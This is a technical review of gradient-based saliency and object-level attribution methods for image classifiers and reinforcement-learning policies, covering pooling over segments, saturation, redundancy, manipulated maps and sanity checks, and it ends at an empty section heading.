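Hutson and colleagues first define an unpooled loss, which multiplies each squared error by the signed gradient ∂a/∂xᵢ. Their pooled formula uses the absolute value of the gradient instead. The published conference version has the same two equations. Taken literally, the unpooled loss would not work, because it would reward the world model for larger errors at pixels with negative gradients. For example, a pixel with a gradient of −0.05 and an error of 10 would add −5 to the loss, and doubling the error would change that to −20.

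*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) avoids negative weights by squaring the gradient. If gᵢ is the gradient of the value function with respect to one component of the state, and eᵢ is the model's error in that component, the error changes the estimated value by roughly gᵢeᵢ. With a loss of (Σ gᵢeᵢ)², errors with opposite effects could cancel, so a prediction could be far off and still have zero loss. The paper uses Σ gᵢ²eᵢ² instead, which is zero only if every component with a nonzero gradient is predicted without error.

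The same reasoning applied to pixels would favour squared gradients over the absolute gradients that PSP uses. If the gradients within each region of the example were equally large, squaring would turn the 5 to 1 ratio into 25 to 1 and raise the agent's share before mixing from 20% to 56%. It would also make the weights depend more on the few largest gradients, which may be noise.

The sign of a gradient can mislead even in explanations, which have no loss that could turn negative. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects balls. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, but brightening a dark ball on a white background makes it stand out less. The gradients have opposite signs although the ball matters equally in both pictures. An object with light and dark parts could have gradients of both signs, which would partly cancel in a signed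 average.

In *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) compared signed and absolute gradients on a network that detects whether a patient received a contrast agent before a chest scan. They masked pixels from most to least important and in the reverse order, and measured how much more accuracy fell in the first case. On their scale, where random importance scores get 0, the signed plain gradient got 0.1 and the absolute gradient got 4.9. The signed ranking put pixels with negative gradients last, even though they supported the correct answer.

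The sign mattered less when the plain gradient was averaged over segments and compared with outlines drawn with a clinical expert. Taking absolute values changed the best overlap only from 0.54 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match. It raised the best overlap for integrated gradients from 0.36 to 0.63, but lowered it for a related method, expected gradients, from 0.55 to 0.42. The overlap measures agreement with an expert, and the network may have used other parts of the scan.

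### The noise that averaging leaves behind

Taking absolute values has its own drawback, which is that noise alone can give a region a positive score. Suppose a region has no influence on the action and its gradients are Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As the region grows, the average of the signed gradients approaches zero, but the average of the absolute values approaches σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, because negative values no longer cancel positive ones.

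Using more pixels doesn't lower this floor, but it does make the estimate of the noise more precise. The typical scatter around the floor is about 5% with 200 independent pixels and about 1% with 4,000. In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0125 would account for the background's entire score of 0.01, and so for nearly all of its 81% share of the weight.

The floor also hides weak effects. If every pixel of an object has a real gradient equal to σ, plus the same noise, the object's score is about 1.17σ, only 46% higher than the score of a region with no influence. Scores for very small regions are unreliable because they average so few pixels. The mean of four pixels of pure noise typically differs from the floor by 38%, so in a picture with many tiny masks, one of them may rank high by luck.

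SmoothGrad has a lower floor because it averages each pixel's signed gradients before taking absolute values. Even a few noisy copies would lower the floor, and 50 copies with independent fluctuations would reduce it by a factor of about seven, to 0.11σ.

Rescaling can make the noise worse. PSP's weights average 1 in every image, however small the gradients are. When the policy barely responds to anything in the image, the map may be mostly noise, and rescaling amplifies that noise to the same scale as a strong signal. The uniform part of the weight reduces this effect only slightly.

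### XRAI

Before PSP, *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) pooled integrated gradients over segments for image classifiers. It divides the image into segments at six levels of detail, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular segmentation. It also widens every segment by five pixels to include its edges, since the scores on either side of an edge are often related.

XRAI then builds a mask by repeatedly adding the segment that brings the highest attribution per unit of area, until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. It ranks the segments by the order in which it added them. Like PSP, XRAI divides by area, but it keeps the signs of the attributions. Keeping the signs makes sense for integrated gradients because their total matches a change in the network's output. In the paper's example, adding a dog to a picture of a cat lowers the score for "cat" from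 1.0 to 0.6, so the dog's pixels should sum to −0.4.

A small simulation shows why the total score for a group of pixels can be steadier than the score for a single pixel. Kapishnikov and colleagues generated functions of two pixels that peaked at one combination of values, where both pixels were equally important. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one pixel a score of zero, but the two scores always added up to 1. Adding plain gradients together doesn't help in this case, because both are zero at the peak.

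To test the rankings on real photographs, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each image completely, then sharpened it, starting with the highest-ranked parts. They plotted the classifier's confidence in its original answer against the amount of information restored, measured by the image's compressed size. The table gives the area under that curve for two classifiers, and higher is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | Inception |
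|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Plain gradient | 0.521 | 0.480 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.278 |

XRAI uses the same integrated gradients as the third row, so its large gain over that row comes from using regions. But Grad-CAM does about as well without segmentation, by producing smooth blobs, so much of the gain may come from highlighting connected areas. The test favours connected areas because isolated sharp pixels in a blurred picture compress badly, so a speckled map uses up its allowance of information quickly. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose this measure because counting pixels would have penalised connected regions, and because clutter is harder for people to interpret.

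XRAI's lead is clearer when the methods are compared with the true outlines of objects, where it scores 0.836 against 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for integrated gradients. A method that works with segments has an advantage there, and matching an outline doesn't prove that the classifier used the object.

The plain gradient's results are the least encouraging for PSP, which pools exactly this signal. The plain gradient beats the edge detector only modestly on confidence, and on accuracy it loses to the edge detector on ResNet50 (0.532 against 0.552). The comparison uses classifiers rather than policies and doesn't include pooled plain gradients, so it doesn't show how much pooling would have helped.

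### Masking the object instead

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, wanted scores for whole objects too, but considered the derivative with respect to an object hard to define. So they painted over each object in the game Ms. Pac-Man with the background colour and measured the change in the Q-value of the chosen action:

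w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

Here s is the original screen and s₀ is the screen without the object. A positive w means the object is "good" (its presence raises the expected reward), and a negative w means it is "bad", like a threatening ghost. PSP loses this distinction because it uses absolute values. Masking also comes closer to measuring how much the agent relies on an object, although it measures the effect on the Q-value and not on what the agent does next.

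Masking takes more computation when there are many objects. Iyer and colleagues count two forward passes per object, but the original screen needs only one pass in total, so k objects require k + 1 passes. That is fine for explaining a few moments of a game. A pooled gradient needs one forward and one backward pass however many objects there are, which matters when a method scores every image in training. Masking also requires a plausible replacement for the object, which is easier to produce on a plain game screen than in a kitchen.

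*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a related paper on the same method, describes these maps as clearer and more meaningful than pixel maps. Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 people. Participants watched a clip and then judged whether a set of maps belonged to it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another task, participants predicted the agent's next move. Those who saw the object maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw ordinary screenshots were right 56.5% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

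Clearer maps did not make the agent more predictable overall, but the results varied between trials. In one trial, three quarters of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the dots. In another trial, the screenshots worked better. The maps gave people information that the screenshots didn't, but they left out the walls and didn't show what each object was.

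### When the segments are not the objects

Pooling depends on good outlines, but SAM's outlines aren't based on what a policy needs. For each prompt, SAM proposes masks for a whole, a part and a subpart. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) shows that the mask with the highest confidence score may cover only part of a person. *SAMRefiner* (2025) finds that prompting with a grid tends to split images into fine pieces whose size is hard to control.

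This over-segmentation is often harmless for PSP. SAM usually divided Hutson and colleagues' simulated cheetah into several segments, but training still worked. This is partly because splitting an object doesn't change the sum of its gradients, so its total weight stays the same and only the distribution within it changes.

Splitting can even be useful. Suppose that 30 of the agent's 200 pixels form a rear leg with a mean gradient of 0.2, and the other 170 pixels average about 0.024. As one segment, the whole agent scores 0.05 and gets a weight of 3.9. If it is split in two, the leg gets a weight of about 15 and the rest gets 1.9. Hutson and colleagues saw maps that highlighted only the rear leg when it was the only leg near the ground, and others that highlighted the entire cheetah. A difference like this may reflect a change in the policy's sensitivity or in where SAM drew the outlines,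 so anyone comparing scores between frames should check the masks first.

Pooling is useful only if the segments are larger than a pixel and smaller than the whole image. Single-pixel segments would reproduce the raw speckled map, while one segment covering the whole image would make every weight 1. The best size between these extremes depends on how noisy the gradients are and how small the decisive parts are.

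Merging an object with its surroundings in one mask does more damage than splitting the object. Hutson and colleagues used a task in which a one-legged hopper stands on a platform in front of a black-and-white video. The platform is hard to tell from the video, and they attributed a smaller version of SAM's worse results to poor segmentation of the platform. If a mask includes both the platform and the video, their gradients are averaged together.

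A small object's score can be too low for two reasons. We can add a nine-pixel ball to the worked example, in place of some background, and give it a gradient of 0.5, ten times the agent's. The ball covers far less than 1% of the image, so clipping at the 99th percentile cuts its gradient to 0.05, the same as the agent's. The ball is also only three pixels wide, so it can fit between the points of PSP's grid. If SAM misses it, its pixels go into the leftover mask with the background and get a score of 0.0101, which nearly removes the object with the strongest influence on the action from the ranking. Using more grid points and a higher cap would help, but would take more computation and leave the scores more exposed to extreme values.

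Relations between objects are a harder problem, because no segment contains them. A hopper may choose its next push from the distance between its foot and the platform. Moving either one changes the action, but moving both together doesn't. The object scores can show that the foot and the platform both matter, but not whether the policy responds to the distance between them or to each separately. The signed gradients contain some of this information, because shifting the foot and shifting the platform in the same direction have opposite effects on the action, but taking the absolute value removes it.

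Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that PSP assumes objects can be ranked by importance. This may be tolerable for a world model, since drawing the foot and the platform accurately also preserves the distance between them. But someone trying to explain the hopper's behaviour would still have to move the objects separately and together to find out that the policy uses that distance.

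## When does a correct gradient give the wrong answer?

An object ranking can be wrong even if the masks are perfect and the gradient has no noise. The gradient measures the effect of slight changes to the image, but people mostly use the ranking to decide about large changes, such as painting over a towel or moving the robot to another kitchen. Simple formulas show where these effects differ. In most of them, a is the action and each x measures how clearly one object shows up in the image, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible).

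### Saturation

Suppose the policy responds to the carrot with a = tanh(10x), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With the carrot in full view (x = 1), the gradient is about 0.00000008, yet removing the carrot changes the action from 1 to 0. If the carrot fades to x = 0.2, the action is still 0.96.

Saturation doesn't always spoil the ranking. Many robot policies pass each action component through a final tanh to keep it within the motor's limits. Near a limit, this tanh shrinks the component's gradient by the same factor for every pixel, so the ranking for that component stays the same. The ranking goes wrong when the levelling-off happens deeper in the network and affects only some objects:

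a = tanh(10x₁) + 0.1x₂

Here x₁ is the carrot and x₂ is the towel. With both in full view, the towel's gradient is over a million times the carrot's, but removing the carrot changes the action ten times as much as removing the towel.

Pooling doesn't fix this, because all of the carrot's pixels act through the same saturated function. Their gradients are all tiny, and so is the average. In a real network, noise in the gradient would determine the carrot's rank.

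The usual remedy for saturation is to average the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends this and still lists saturation as a weakness of every purely local method. Its example is a function that rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a gradient of 0.034 at 1. For tanh(10x), averaging the gradient from 0 to 1 gives the carrot a score of 1, which matches the effect of removing it.

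The repair needs enough steps because nearly all of the change happens in the first fifth of the path. If one evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, a single step reproduces the original gradient, ten steps give a score of 0.50, and 100 steps give 0.95.

The path can also cause errors. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on molecular networks with known inner workings, traces some failures of integrated gradients to a spike in the gradient near the end of the path. There, a slight rise in one unit's activation changes several other units and then the output. The spike affects the attribution scores even though it has little to do with the molecule itself.

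Evidence from language models suggests that averaging gradients along a path helps only modestly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared importance scores for 116 internal features with the measured effect of changing each one. In the nonlinear case, the correlation was 0.28 for integrated gradients, which use this average, and −0.01 for a saliency score.

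### Redundancy

A policy may be able to get the same information from two places. For example, it might locate a plate from the plate itself (x₁) or from its shadow (x₂), using whichever is clearer, so that its action is a = max(x₁, x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, the whole gradient is on the plate, but removing the plate (x₁ = 0) changes the action by only 0.1, because the policy then uses the shadow.

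In another form of redundancy, either source is enough by itself, as in a = min(1, x₁ + x₂). The common measures give different answers for the two policies:

| Measure | max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.9) | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Change when one object disappears | 0.1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
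| Change when both disappear | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients miss the shadow in the first policy because the plate is clearer at every point on the path. SmoothGrad detects it because the noise sometimes makes the shadow clearer than the plate. In the second policy, integrated gradients detect the shadow and SmoothGrad misses it. Masking one object at a time, the usual check on a gradient map, underestimates the importance of both objects in both policies. Only masking them together shows how much the policy depends on them, and a scene with ten objects has 45 pairs to test.

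Pooling the gradient over a mask solves the redundancy problem if both sources lie inside that mask. If x₁ and x₂ were two edges of the plate, their average gradient would be the same whichever edge the policy was using. Pooling doesn't help with a plate and a shadow that have separate masks.

Redundancy in the training data causes a related problem because it lets different policies learn to use different sources. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once be faithful to the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and rank every pair. In the proof, two features have opposite orders of importance in equally good models, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the next.

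In their survey of 77 public datasets, feature rankings were unstable in 68%. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but meant reporting interchangeable features as tied. The theorem concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, not a map of one image, but the same instability could arise when a gripper and its shadow always move together. A high score for the shadow may then reflect the random seed more than the task.

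### Maps that change when the decision doesn't

In the plate example, raising the shadow from 0.9 to 1.01 moves the whole gradient from the plate to the shadow while the action changes by only 0.01. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed similar behavior in image classifiers. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness steps. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether they ranked pixels by plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

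Random shifts affect object scores less than pixel scores, because they left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact and changed only local pockets, which pooling averages out. Pooling protects less well against deliberate changes. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for a barely visible change that would concentrate the importance scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". They had outlined the cloud with a segmentation algorithm, so pooling over those segments would have ranked the cloud highly too.

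Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, adjusted a photograph to bring its map close to that of an unrelated photograph, while penalizing changes to the network's output. A picture of a dog could be given the map of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each, and every image kept its classification.

They attribute this to sharp curvature in the surface formed by images with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so a short step along the surface can turn the gradient a lot without changing the output. They proved that the turn is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature has no limit.

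To limit it, Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map with a smooth curve, log(1 + exp(βx))/β, in place of each ReLU. A smaller β makes the curve rounder, and they found that a value around 1 works well. The plate policy can be written with a ReLU as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). Smoothing it with β = 1 splits the gradient 0.52 to 0.48 between plate and shadow, which better describes a policy that can use either. This method takes only one pass, but the map describes a smoothed copy of the network, not the one that controls the robot.

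Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their maps differ because the network itself is fragile, and that the gradient correctly measures its sensitivity before and after the change. This is a fair defence of the gradient as a measurement, but it doesn't help someone who wants one ranking for a whole stretch of video, where camera noise changes every frame. Averaging object scores over several frames would be an easy precaution.

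### Directions that training leaves free

Suppose the background has the same brightness c in every training image. A policy could then have the form

a = f(s) + k(b − c)

where s is everything the task requires and b is the brightness of the background. In training, b always equals c, so the second term is zero and the policy behaves the same for every k. But its gradient on the background is k, which could be 0 or 1,000. Training provides no reason to change k, so it may simply keep a value that comes from the random initial weights. Hutson and colleagues suspect that this is why their unpooled gradient weights worked badly in front of a static background.

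Pooling doesn't fix this problem. If the free gradient covers the whole background, its average is just as large. If it varies randomly from pixel to pixel, it raises the score like any other noise.

Painting the background black isn't a safe check either, because black never appeared there in training. The action would shift by kc, and the test would seem to confirm that the background matters. The background does matter if the robot is about to move to a new kitchen, but it has no effect in the old one.

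Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that for a given classifier, one can build another that agrees with it on all the data but whose gradient map can be almost anything. This is possible because images that actually occur vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. If a scene varies in 20 ways and its image has 12,288 values, training leaves 12,268 directions unconstrained.

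In their example, a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, and the gradient shows the discrimination. The bank then adds each applicant's tax as an input, which is always 0.4 × income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. The new term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradients become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look negligible.

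The trick also works on images. Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers so that their gradient maps showed the number 42 for every picture, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The problem also arises without deliberate manipulation, because ordinary training sets the free directions more or less at random. Anders and colleagues consider this one source of the noise in gradient maps.

One proposed remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. For the policy above, this would remove k entirely. The remedy requires estimating those directions at each image, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards for a set of small colour photographs. Removing k also hides a weakness, because a policy with a large k will misbehave if someone repaints the wall.

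Changing the training gets rid of the weakness itself. If the background varies from one episode to the next, any k other than zero causes errors, so the policy learns to reduce it. Adding random noise to the images has a similar effect. Take a policy ws + k(b − c) that should learn the action w₀s, where s varies around zero with variance V. With noise of variance σ² on both inputs, the expected squared error is

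(w − w₀)²V + w²σ² + k²σ²

This is smallest when k = 0 and w = w₀V/(V + σ²). With V = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the policy loses all of its response to the background but only 1% of its response to s. The noise favors shrinking both responses, but shrinking the response to s also makes the policy less accurate.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proves that an image classifier is robust to tiny noise in directions outside the data to exactly the extent that its gradient does not point in those directions. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on deliberately altered images, with noise, or with a penalty on large gradients all had this robustness.

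They also found that too much robustness is harmful, and the formula suggests how that could affect an agent. If s varies little in training, with V = 0.01, the same noise halves the policy's response to s. An obstacle that appears in only a few episodes is this sort of input, so noise could clean up the gradient map while making the policy less responsive to the obstacle.

### Signals held in memory

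Suppose a light at step 1 shows which way a robot must turn at step 10. The robot stores the signal, h₁ = x₁, copies it from step to step, hₜ = hₜ₋₁, and turns according to a₁₀ = h₁₀. At step 10 the light is off and the action depends only on the stored signal, so the gradient with respect to the current frame is zero. At step 1 the light is on, but the action at that step doesn't depend on it. A method that takes the gradient of each action only with respect to the frame at the same step therefore gives the light a score of zero in every frame. Pooling averages these scores, so the result is still zero, although the robot can't do the task without the light.

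Continuing the backward pass to step 1 gives the correct gradient of 1 if the memory copies its contents exactly, but a memory that has to withstand noise will often saturate. For example, the rule hₜ = tanh(10hₜ₋₁) holds a value near 1 or −1 indefinitely and corrects small errors. Each step through it multiplies the gradient by 0.00000008, leaving practically nothing after two steps. The better the memory protects the signal, the smaller the gradient becomes. Changing the light in the first frame and running the episode again would reveal the dependence.

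### Sensitivity without relevance, and the reverse

All the failures so far concern the difference between local sensitivity and reliance, but the policy may also rely on the wrong things. If the best action depends only on a glass in the robot's way, a = x₁, but the policy has learned to follow the towel instead, a = 0.5x₂, the gradient is 0 for the glass and 0.5 for the towel. Removing either object would confirm this. Pooling or otherwise processing the map can't help, because the error is in the policy. For a method that trains on its own maps, Hutson and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem, in which the agent has neither a good policy nor a good world model from which to learn one.

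Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the correct label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor. This is the strongest theoretical support for reading relevance from gradients, but a relevant region can still have almost no gradient, for instance because the classifier is already certain. The result also doesn't carry over directly to policies, since a task may have several equally good actions, and a perfect policy could use a distractor to choose between them.

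Ordinary classifiers fall well short of this ideal. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked the pixels of each training image by gradient size. They made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones, then trained new networks on each. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the networks trained on the first dataset should be more accurate.

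For simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the pixels the gradient ranked highest were more informative than those it ranked lowest. On pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For deeper networks on two sets of object photographs, the lowest-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy than the highest-ranked ones when the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. Gradient rankings were much better for networks trained to resist deliberately altered images, and the top-ranked pixels were consistently more informative.

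This test trains new networks, so it measures how much information the pixels contain, not whether the original network used it. A new network can use pixels that the original did not use. It might even recognise an object from the outline of its removed pixels.

Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other with a fixed square pattern that carries no information. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers. Yet the gradient highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. Averaging over the two blocks wouldn't remove the pattern from the map, since the gradient is spread across it.

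The digit's changing position caused this. When the digit was always on top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the effect feature leakage, because the map for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images. They proved that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In their simplified data, the gradient is equally large in every block that could contain the signal and zero in the blocks that never contain it.

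A large gradient on an empty part of the image looks like an error in a classifier, but it may be useful in an agent. The gradient on an empty stretch of road partly reflects what the policy would do if a car began to appear there, and a driver has good reason to watch an empty road. The map would still mislead someone who wants to know what the agent is responding to now, though someone using it to find safe places to blur would err on the side of caution.

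### Which questions the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that replacing the plain gradient with a more sophisticated method can make matters worse. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on adding features in different combinations, have both properties.

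Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule for using a feature's score to predict how the output changes as that feature varies within some range around its present value can beat random guessing for every model in a sufficiently flexible class, which includes ordinary neural networks. The theorem covers questions such as whether the action would change if the carrot became a little darker.

This is because the score also depends on what the function does between the baseline and that range. For example, integrated gradients give the saturated carrot detector a score of 1, although making the carrot a little darker has practically no effect. The opposite happens with a = 4x(1 − x), which is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1. Integrated gradients give a score of 0 at x = 1, where the true slope is −4.

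This is a worst-case result, so integrated gradients may still be informative about some trained networks, but nothing guarantees that they are. Pooling doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem extends to groups of features. The result is compatible with using integrated gradients against saturation, where the question is about the whole distance from the baseline to the image.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which the main theorem doesn't cover, correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough. But nobody knows in advance how small that is. In their experiments, they varied features by up to 10% of their range and asked whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed unusually much. The gradient was sometimes much better than guessing on tables of data, but every method they tried was close to guessing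 on three sets of small images.

The image result is discouraging, but it concerns single pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues sampled ten pixels from each image and tested each one separately. One pixel has very little effect on a classifier. Pooled scores are used for an easier question, about hundreds of pixels at once, and these experiments don't show how well a gradient would do on it.

They recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is certain to work given enough runs. In one of their examples, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting that some change of up to 5% in ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. Most of the runs are needed to search combinations of pixels. Fading a single object in or out varies only one number, so their formula requires just five runs, or 57 if the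 policy's output can change ten times as fast.

A gradient is the right tool for control questions about small changes to the image, such as those caused by camera noise, slowly changing daylight or a gripper that is a millimetre out of place. Using gradients to weight a world model's errors works for some errors but not others. If the model draws a cheetah's leg slightly too dark, the gradient gives a fair estimate of how far the action will shift. But leaving the leg out is a large change, and if the policy's leg detector is saturated, the gradient would give that error almost no weight.

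## Do tests confirm that highlighted regions drive behaviour?

Experiments are needed to find out how often gradient maps mislead in trained networks, because formulas can only show how they might. The easiest experiments test whether a map depends on what the network has learned. If an untrained network produces the same map, the map can't explain much about the trained one.

### Scrambling the network

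In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each layer, they made a new saliency map and compared it with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but could only guess the labels of new images.

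The plain gradient passed both tests because its maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM also passed. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the team scrambled, and they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

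Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several rounds of scrambling, a person could still make out the bird in a photograph, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. A linear model helps explain this. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. Gradient times input gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the second score is zero whatever the weights are, so a bright object on a black background stands out even if the network's weights are random.

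The plain gradient's success is less impressive than it looks, because pure noise would also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for structural similarity (SSIM), one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. For matching patches of two maps, it is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + c) × (2σ₁₂ + d)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

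Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the patches' means, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ their covariance, and c and d small constants. Two unrelated noise patterns have zero covariance, so with variances of 0.04 and a typical d of 0.0009, the second factor is 0.01, which counts as an excellent result. A steadier method with a covariance of 0.02 would get 0.51 and look worse.

It would help to add a simple control that compares the same trained network's maps for two nearly identical frames. If those maps differ as much as the maps of a trained and a scrambled network, the scrambling test shows very little. Ghorbani and colleagues found fragile pixel rankings, so this is a real concern for raw gradient maps. Pooled object scores should be steadier, but they need the same control.

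Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should sometimes survive scrambling. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should stay blank when only the upper layers are scrambled. Skip connections also limit the effect of scrambling. When the team scrambled single layers of a network with such connections, its 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. This is a good defence of maps that survive partial scrambling, but it doesn't justify guided backpropagation's maps staying the same when every layer was scrambled.

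Yet Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, which failed the scrambling test, was clearly better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients at finding regions that mattered to the classifier. They replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred ones and measured the effect on the classifier's output. The two results are compatible if much of the evidence for a class lies along the outlines of objects. Even the edge detector in XRAI's comparison beat the plain gradient on one measure.

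Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps from random and trained networks to the choice of pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so both networks may highlight it, and both maps could be right. They built pictures in which only some of the content mattered. In one set, each picture combined a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with a photograph from another group, such as a baboon, in random positions. The correct label was always the class from the first group.

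Maps from untrained networks highlighted both photographs. In the examples from the trained network, which was about 77% accurate, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the relevant photograph, so guided backpropagation can depend on training. The plain-gradient result is hard to reconcile with BlockMNIST, where the gradient also highlighted a useless pattern next to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps by eye, so the BlockMNIST experiments are stronger evidence about how often irrelevant objects get high scores.

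### Debugging game agents

Rosynski and colleagues say their maps of game-playing agents refute the idea that guided backpropagation acts as an edge detector. They base this partly on how clear and steady the method's maps looked, but an edge detector would also steadily highlight the objects in a simple game. Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on visual inspection.

Their debugging is better evidence. They found the wiring errors in one agent because guided backpropagation gave very different maps for its value and advantage streams. A pure edge detector would have given the same map for both. In another agent, no gradient reached the image from the output. They traced back from each layer in turn and found that the first three layers were learning but the bidirectional layers above them weren't. When they replaced those layers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent layer,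 the upper layers immediately began to learn too.

Adebayo and colleagues may still be right about the pattern within a single map. They rescaled every map to the same range, which removes differences in overall strength, while Rosynski and colleagues learned a lot from those differences. The missing gradient, for example, had nothing to do with which object the map highlighted. The findings of Rosynski and colleagues support using gradients to check that a network is wired correctly, but they don't show that the agent relies most on the brightest object.

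### Blurring instead of differentiating

Greydanus and colleagues object to gradients for another reason. The gradient points towards the small change in the image that would raise an output fastest, and that change may be a pattern of speckles that no game would display. They prefer to blur a small area, which has a clear meaning because it makes the agent less certain of what is there and exactly where it is.

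Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a soft spot with a value of 1 at pixel (i, j) that fades towards 0 around it. The altered frame is

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M

The score for that pixel is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π is the list of the agent's logits. On their 80 by 80 frames, moving the spot five pixels at a time takes 256 forward passes, plus one for the original frame.

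For a slight blur, this score is closely related to the gradient, because each logit changes by about Σ gᵢdᵢ, where gᵢ is its gradient for pixel i and dᵢ is how much the blur changes that pixel. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.8 and 0.2, and blurring turns both into 0.5. If their gradients are 3 and −3, the logit falls by about 1.8. If both gradients are 3, the effects cancel and the score is zero, even though the mean absolute gradient is still 3 and brightening both pixels would change the logit.

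Blurring is good at detecting reliance on edges and fine detail but can miss reliance on overall brightness. It also leaves areas of uniform colour unchanged, so the middle of a large, plain object gets no score. This is a drawback for anyone using the scores to rank objects rather than viewing them as an image.

The main evidence for the method is the hint-pixel experiment. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames whose hint pixels showed the expert's move, and control agents on frames whose hint pixels were random, so that the controls had to use the game itself. The blur maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games. The controls make this a good test, but an easy one, because the other agents could get almost everything they needed from a conspicuous cue.

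### When the test picks the winner

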